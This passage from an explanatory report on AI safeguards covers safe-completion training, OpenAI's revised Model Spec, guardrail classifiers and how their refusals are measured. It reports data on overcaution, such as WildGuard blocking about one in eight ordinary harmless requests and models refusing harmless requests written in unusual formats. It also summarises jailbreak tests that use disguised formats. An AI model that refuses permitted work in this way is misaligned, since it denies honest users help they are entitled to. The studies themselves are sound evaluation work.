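These ratings are good evidence that people prefer the new replies, but weaker evidence about how dangerous those replies are. The raters were chosen for their record on general office work, and someone without specialist knowledge may not recognise a dangerous detail.

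The largest gain in the automatic scores should also be interpreted with care. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scored 1 and a reply with safety advice scored 2, so a model could gain a point just by adding the advice. In the controlled experiment, the gains were much smaller on harmless and dual-use prompts, where honest users would benefit most.

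The method also seems to make failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies overall, so replies with that potential for harm fell by more than these percentages suggest. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, safety stayed level while helpfulness rose by about half a point. The lower severity fits the design of the reward, which penalises serious violations more than slight ones. Training on refusals alone, by contrast, teaches a model little about what to leave out once it has decided to answer.

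None of these measures shows whether the unsafe replies were correct. The prompts also came from everyday use of ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence of how well the new training would work against a determined attacker who has studied it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

The 2025 Model Spec required models to follow instructions except in categories that require "refusal or safe completion". On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Judging answers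 fits well with this value, because the consequences depend on what the model provides.

But OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a model should work out what people want instead of following their words literally, and that new sections of the rulebook cover how to use past chats and memories for this. This context could supply some of the information an answer lacks, such as whether the person asking about fireworks has spent months planning a licensed display. A long history is harder to fake than one reassuring sentence, but it isn't proof, and new users have no history.

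The change is smaller than the new structure suggests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority among instructions fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This is a weakness for dual-use questions, which are difficult because a reasonable person could answer them either way. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the document is better evidence of the company's aims than of how its models behave.

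### Separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and add a guardrail, a separate classifier that reads the request, the answer or both, and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if it finds forbidden content. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check both. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which Anthropic uses to generate their training examples.

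A guardrail that checks a model's answers has to do so before the user sees them. Checking the whole reply first makes the user wait, while checking it as the model writes may mean cutting it off after some of the content has already appeared.

Checking every reply also takes computing power. Suppose a thorough check uses half as much computing as the reply itself. Running it on every reply would add 50% to the total. If a quick check that uses 1% as much computing as the reply ran on every reply and passed 2% of them to the thorough check, the two together would add only 2%. However, the thorough check would never receive anything the quick one missed. Latent Guard avoids most of this extra computing.

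Guardrails differ a great deal in how they balance protection against false refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested two open guardrails that read requests. They published the share of harmful requests blocked and the gaps between that share and the shares for two kinds of harmless request, which imply the following rates:

| Guardrail | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests chosen to sound harmful, blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
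|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% |

WildGuard has a perfect score in the first column, but a company that installed it might turn away about one in eight ordinary users. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so the smaller ones are uncertain. Commercial systems can also turn away ordinary users, as Jordan found with the classifier on Claude Opus 5.

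### Whose refusals are they?

When a company tests a model with a guardrail attached, the refusal rate combines the work of both. Zhang and colleagues separated them. A guardrail's refusal is always the same fixed text, and the chat model never sees a request that the guardrail has blocked, so the two kinds of refusal cannot overlap. The guardrail's share of the refusals is

share = blocked by guardrail / (blocked by guardrail + refused by model)

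In one test of 100 harmful requests, the guardrail blocked 28 and the model refused 34 of the rest, so the guardrail accounted for 28 of the 62 requests stopped, or 45%. Across four such tests, its share was between 41% and 45%. The share fell to 0% when the guardrail could not read the part of the input that contained the request. It rose to 99% when the evaluators gave the guardrail a plain version of a request that the attacker had disguised. Providing the plain version cut the rate of successful attacks from between 25% and 48% to about 1%, but no guardrail in use would have that version. A table of results could describe all three settings in the same words, even though the guardrail had access to different information in each.

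The same method showed a large difference between two other guardrails. The system with the first guardrail refused 100 of 100 harmful requests, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. The system with the second refused 91, but all of those refusals came from the chat model's own safety training, so the score would mislead a company deciding whether to buy that guardrail.

The share does not show how much harm the guardrail prevented, as Zhang and colleagues make clear. A guardrail that reads requests acts before the model, so its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a model alone refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. If a guardrail blocks 95 and the model refuses two of the remaining five, 97 are stopped in total. The guardrail's share is 98%, but adding it stopped only seven more requests. To measure that difference, testers also have to run the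 model with the guardrail switched off.

### Harmless requests as a control

A safeguard that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether something like this happens in tests that disguise requests in an unusual text format. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, each in plain text and in the unusual format. Their main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

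| Model | Harmful refused, unusual format | Harmless refused, unusual format | Harm gap, unusual format | Harm gap, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 99% | 0 points | 82 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 30% | 61 points | 81 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 93% | 48% | 45 points | 79 points |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 63% | 28 points | 37 points |

Llama distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well in plain text, but it no longer did so in this format. It appears to be the safest of the four when only the harmful requests are counted. In another unusual format that Llama could read, its harm gap was 18 points, so the result also depends on the format.

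The 99% is not evidence that the model recognises disguised harm. Some products may still lose little by refusing every request in such formats, if honest people rarely write that way. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this.

Harmless controls can also show progress that the usual score misses. When Zhang and colleagues followed one model through successive stages of post-training, its refusals of disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance, while its harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points. The controls also showed a fault in one of the team's output judges, which counted 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless requests as successful jailbreaks. The models were all small, and larger ones may be better at reading unusual formats, but controls are needed for models of any size.

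Safe-completion training needs a stricter test than a refusal rate, because a model could refuse no one and still give vague answers to harmless requests. Testers should check both whether the model answers these requests and whether its answers are complete and correct.

### Do specific reasons reduce false refusals?

Some false refusals come from how developers write training examples. A typical refusal example opens with a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers separated the two parts. They fine-tuned four small base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety replies were written. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two tests of harmless requests that sound harmful and two of harmful requests.

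| Safety replies used in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% and 60% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason only, naming the act requested | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Training the model with specific reasons instead of stock refusals considerably reduced false refusals. After training with stock refusals, the model would not explain how to blow up a balloon. After training with reasons alone, it gave the steps but still warned against blowing up a house.

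The stock phrase seems to lower the answer rate because it is the same every time. Varying it raised the rate to 55% on both harmless tests, still below the rate for reasons alone. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason lowered the rate to 44% and 46%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. The researchers also added the stock refusal only to training replies about requests that contained a certain word. When the word was "money", the answer rate for harmless requests containing it fell from 60% to 36%.

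The improvement came with a small loss of safety. Mistral-7B answered 83% and 85% of the harmless requests after training on specific reasons, up from 49% and 55%, but it also answered 6% and 8% of the harmful ones, up from 1% and 0%. On four sets of jailbreaks, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on stock refusals with reasons. A few more failures by the model may be acceptable if a company also checks answers with a guardrail that catches them. The company would need to test this, because the guardrail may miss the same requests as the model.

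### Honest users and prevented harm

The best argument for strict safeguards is that wrongly refusing a request can do far less harm than wrongly answering one. Someone wrongly refused an answer about fireworks loses some time and can ask a supplier, but someone given working instructions for a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, and the company cannot take the answer back. Safe-completions strengthen this argument because they give honest users at least part of what they need, so strict safeguards do those users less harm.

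The best argument for looser safeguards is that honest users far outnumber wrongdoers, and some honest users are trying to prevent harm. Wrongly refusing a network defender, as in the cases Campbell and colleagues counted, could leave a network open to attack. Refusing a wrongdoer may also do little good if the person can find the information elsewhere or use a model with weaker safeguards.

Whether WildGuard's stricter blocking is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful answer on the subject could do. WildGuard blocked 19 more of every 100 harmful requests than Llama Guard 3, and 12 more of every 100 ordinary harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests WildGuard would block 19 more harmful ones and about 12,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 630 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. In the earlier bicycle lock example, an answer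 to a thief did 50 euros of expected damage and an answer to an honest cyclist was worth one euro. At those values, the extra blocking would prevent 950 euros of theft and cost honest people about 12,000 euros. If each harmful answer did a million euros of expected damage, it would prevent 19 million euros of damage for the same cost.

Those calculations are rough. They favour the strict guardrail because the chat model would have refused some of the 19 requests by itself. They also count the whole value of an answer as lost for every refused user, although some would rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Neither correction is likely to reverse the result for bicycle locks or for weapons. A company would therefore do better to set strictness by subject, with a strict check on answers about biological weapons and perhaps none on answers about bicycle locks.
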